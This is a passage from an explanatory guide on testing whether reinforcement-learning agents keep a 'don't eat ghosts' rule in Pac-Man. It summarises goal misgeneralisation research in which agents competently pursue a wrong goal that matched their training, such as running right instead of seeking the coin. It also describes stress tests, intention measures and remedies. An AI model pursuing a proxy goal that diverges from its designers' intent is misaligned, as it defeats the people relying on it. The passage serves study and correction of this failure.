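Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on small mazes to see how much their behaviour could differ. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many went for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated competently. In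 another, 512 agents learned to reach a white line. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

If one training run in 500 produced a policy that eats ghosts, a test of 20 policies would miss the problem 96% of the time. If none of the 20 eats ghosts, the same formula as before shows only that fewer than about 14% of training runs go wrong. Playing more games with the same 20 policies doesn't improve this figure. A designer who intends to use one policy should therefore test that policy, while a researcher who recommends a training method needs to test many.

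The spread between policies matters as well as the average. Among Neufeld and colleagues' DQN agents that learned the "hungry" rule from screen images, the average agent missed the deadline in 14% of games and won 65%, while the best missed it in 7% and won 86%.

### Rules that match only in training

An agent can comply in every training game because it has learned a different rule that gives the same result there. "Stay away from power pellets" and "don't eat ghosts" are almost indistinguishable in games that begin with dangerous ghosts. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when such an agent competently follows the wrong rule in new conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, and distinguishes it from being given the wrong goal.

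*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, but it had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

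A raw success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many informative training levels an agent needs. In one of their mazes, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough.

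They also tried having a second program choose the training levels. It favours levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program picks more of those levels. In the corner maze, it was then enough for 1% of the levels to be informative. However, this method requires the best possible score or an estimate of it. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version's estimates were so poor that the agent did worse than with ordinary training.

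For vegan Pac-Man, the informative games start with the ghosts already scared. Making them 10% of training is a reasonable first guess, but the right share depends on the task, so the designer has to check whether the trained agent still eats ghosts.

An agent that used to eat ghosts needs more checking than one that never did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them on one target and then another. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. For each agent, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had never had to choose between. Agents trained on two targets were still attracted to features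 of the first after 3 million steps of training on the second. That training never penalised them for going to the first target, though, so a penalty for eating ghosts may remove more of the old attraction.

### Stress tests

Each stress test changes one condition and compares the results with those from the same games without the change. The win rate matters as much as the number of ghosts eaten. An agent that eats ghosts has probably learned the wrong rule if it otherwise plays well, but if it plays badly, it may just be unable to handle the new condition.

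The most basic test is to run the agent in new mazes. These should have corridors, junctions and dead ends in different places, and power pellets where the agent can't easily avoid them.

Changing the ghosts' colours tests what the agent recognises them by. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that such choices depended on whether the agent had happened to learn to detect yellow through the red or the green colour channel. A vegan agent should spare ghosts of any colour. For a vegetarian agent, the designer has to decide whether the intended rule is "eat only blue ghosts" or "never eat orange ghosts". The two rules agree in every training game but differ when the ghost is green.

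In another test, Pac-Man is in a dead end and a scared ghost blocks the only exit. If the ghost will stay scared for 30 more moves, waiting for it to leave takes at most 30 points off the score. If only two moves are left, waiting may lose the game because the ghost is about to become dangerous. Varying the time left shows how much the agent will give up to spare a ghost. The designer should decide beforehand how much the agent ought to give up, and remember that the ghost may walk into Pac-Man even if the agent waits.

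Making ghosts more valuable has no effect on a fixed policy, because the agent doesn't receive the point values as input. The test works only if a copy of the agent continues training with the new values. In the earlier example of a ghost in the way, eating it was worth 54 points on top of the ghost's own value. With a penalty of 1,637, the agent should start eating that ghost once it is worth more than 1,583 points. The fourth ghost in a row in the arcade game is above that threshold, at 1,600 points.

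If the agent has a filter that blocks ghost-eating, the designer should run the same games with the filter off to see whether the agent eats ghosts. Counting the moves blocked while the filter is on shows how often the agent still tries to eat them. To test whether the agent depends on a penalty, the designer has to keep training a copy of it without the penalty. The copy will probably go back to eating some ghosts, and the useful measurement is how many games that takes.

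### Telling accidents from choices

Some violations will remain, and the remedy depends on whether the agent could have avoided them. To check, the designer can compare the expected number of ghosts eaten after each available move, which is the Q-value for violations with its sign reversed. If the agent has no such Q-values, the designer can estimate these numbers by returning to the saved position, forcing each legal move in turn, and continuing the game many times after each one.

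Here are three invented cases in which Pac-Man ate a ghost:

| Position | Expected ghosts eaten, chosen move | Expected ghosts eaten, safest move | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ghost, open junction | 0.95 | 0.05 | Deliberate |
| Pellet near a ghost | 0.15 | 0.05 | Took a risk to get the pellet |
| Ghosts on both sides | 0.92 | 0.90 | Had almost no choice by then |

If the designer applied Alcaraz's test of responsibility for defeating a norm to eaten ghosts, the agent would be responsible in all three cases, because a safer move was available each time. That test is too strict for a game with random ghosts, where two moves rarely carry exactly the same risk.

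Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure the agent's influence separately. From a model of the environment, they calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of the event that any reasonable policy could achieve, P_max and P_min, and the probability P under the agent's own policy. Then

agency = P_max − P_min

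intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose that near a lone ghost, the policy most likely to eat it would do so 90% of the time, the policy least likely to would do so 10% of the time, and the agent would do so 82% of the time. Agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.9, which is strong evidence that the agent was trying to eat the ghost. When the agent is between two ghosts, the figures might be 95%, 90% and 94.5%. The quotient is again 0.9, but it is weak evidence because agency is only 0.05, meaning the agent's choice made little difference.

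For a sequence of moves, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to moments with high agency. This is useful in Pac-Man because an agent trapped between two ghosts may have had a clear choice a few moves earlier, when it entered the corridor. If the result is still inconclusive, the designer can vary the scenario. For example, they could move one ghost three cells back and see whether Pac-Man then turns away. Whoever does the analysis sets the thresholds for enough agency and a high enough quotient.

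The agent's Q-values can help explain a deliberate violation, particularly if the agent learns them separately for each kind of reward. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents this way, with separate values for ordinary pellets, power pellets, edible ghosts and dying. In a study with 159 participants, those who saw these values were better at working out what each agent prioritised.

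A vegan agent would also need a value for the penalty. Suppose it eats a ghost. If it predicted that the move would gain 180 points from ghosts and lose 140 to the penalty, the penalty is too small. If it predicted the same gain but almost no loss, although the full penalty is 1,637 points, it probably mistook the ghost for one it was allowed to eat or has seldom met that situation in training. If it predicted neither ghost points nor a penalty, it didn't predict the collision.

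### Symptoms and remedies

Several faults can produce the same symptom, so the designer should repeat the tests after each change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Still eats ghosts in its way | The penalty is smaller than the gain from eating in those positions | Raise the penalty and repeat the blocked-exit test |
| Avoids power pellets | The agent has learned to avoid the pellets, or the penalty makes even a small risk too expensive | Start some training games with scared ghosts; lower the penalty if it is far above what is needed |
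| Stalls | The agent earns rewards for compliance, a filter blocks moves it still wants to make, or a strict ranking forbids any risk | Punish violations instead, train with the filter on, or allow a small tolerance |
| Loses more often | The designer added a filter after training, two penalties conflict, or the agent can't tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones | Train with the rule in force, rank the rules and retune the penalties, or improve the agent's inputs |
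| Relapses after further training | The agent has gone on learning from the score without the penalty | Keep the penalty on during all training and test every new version |
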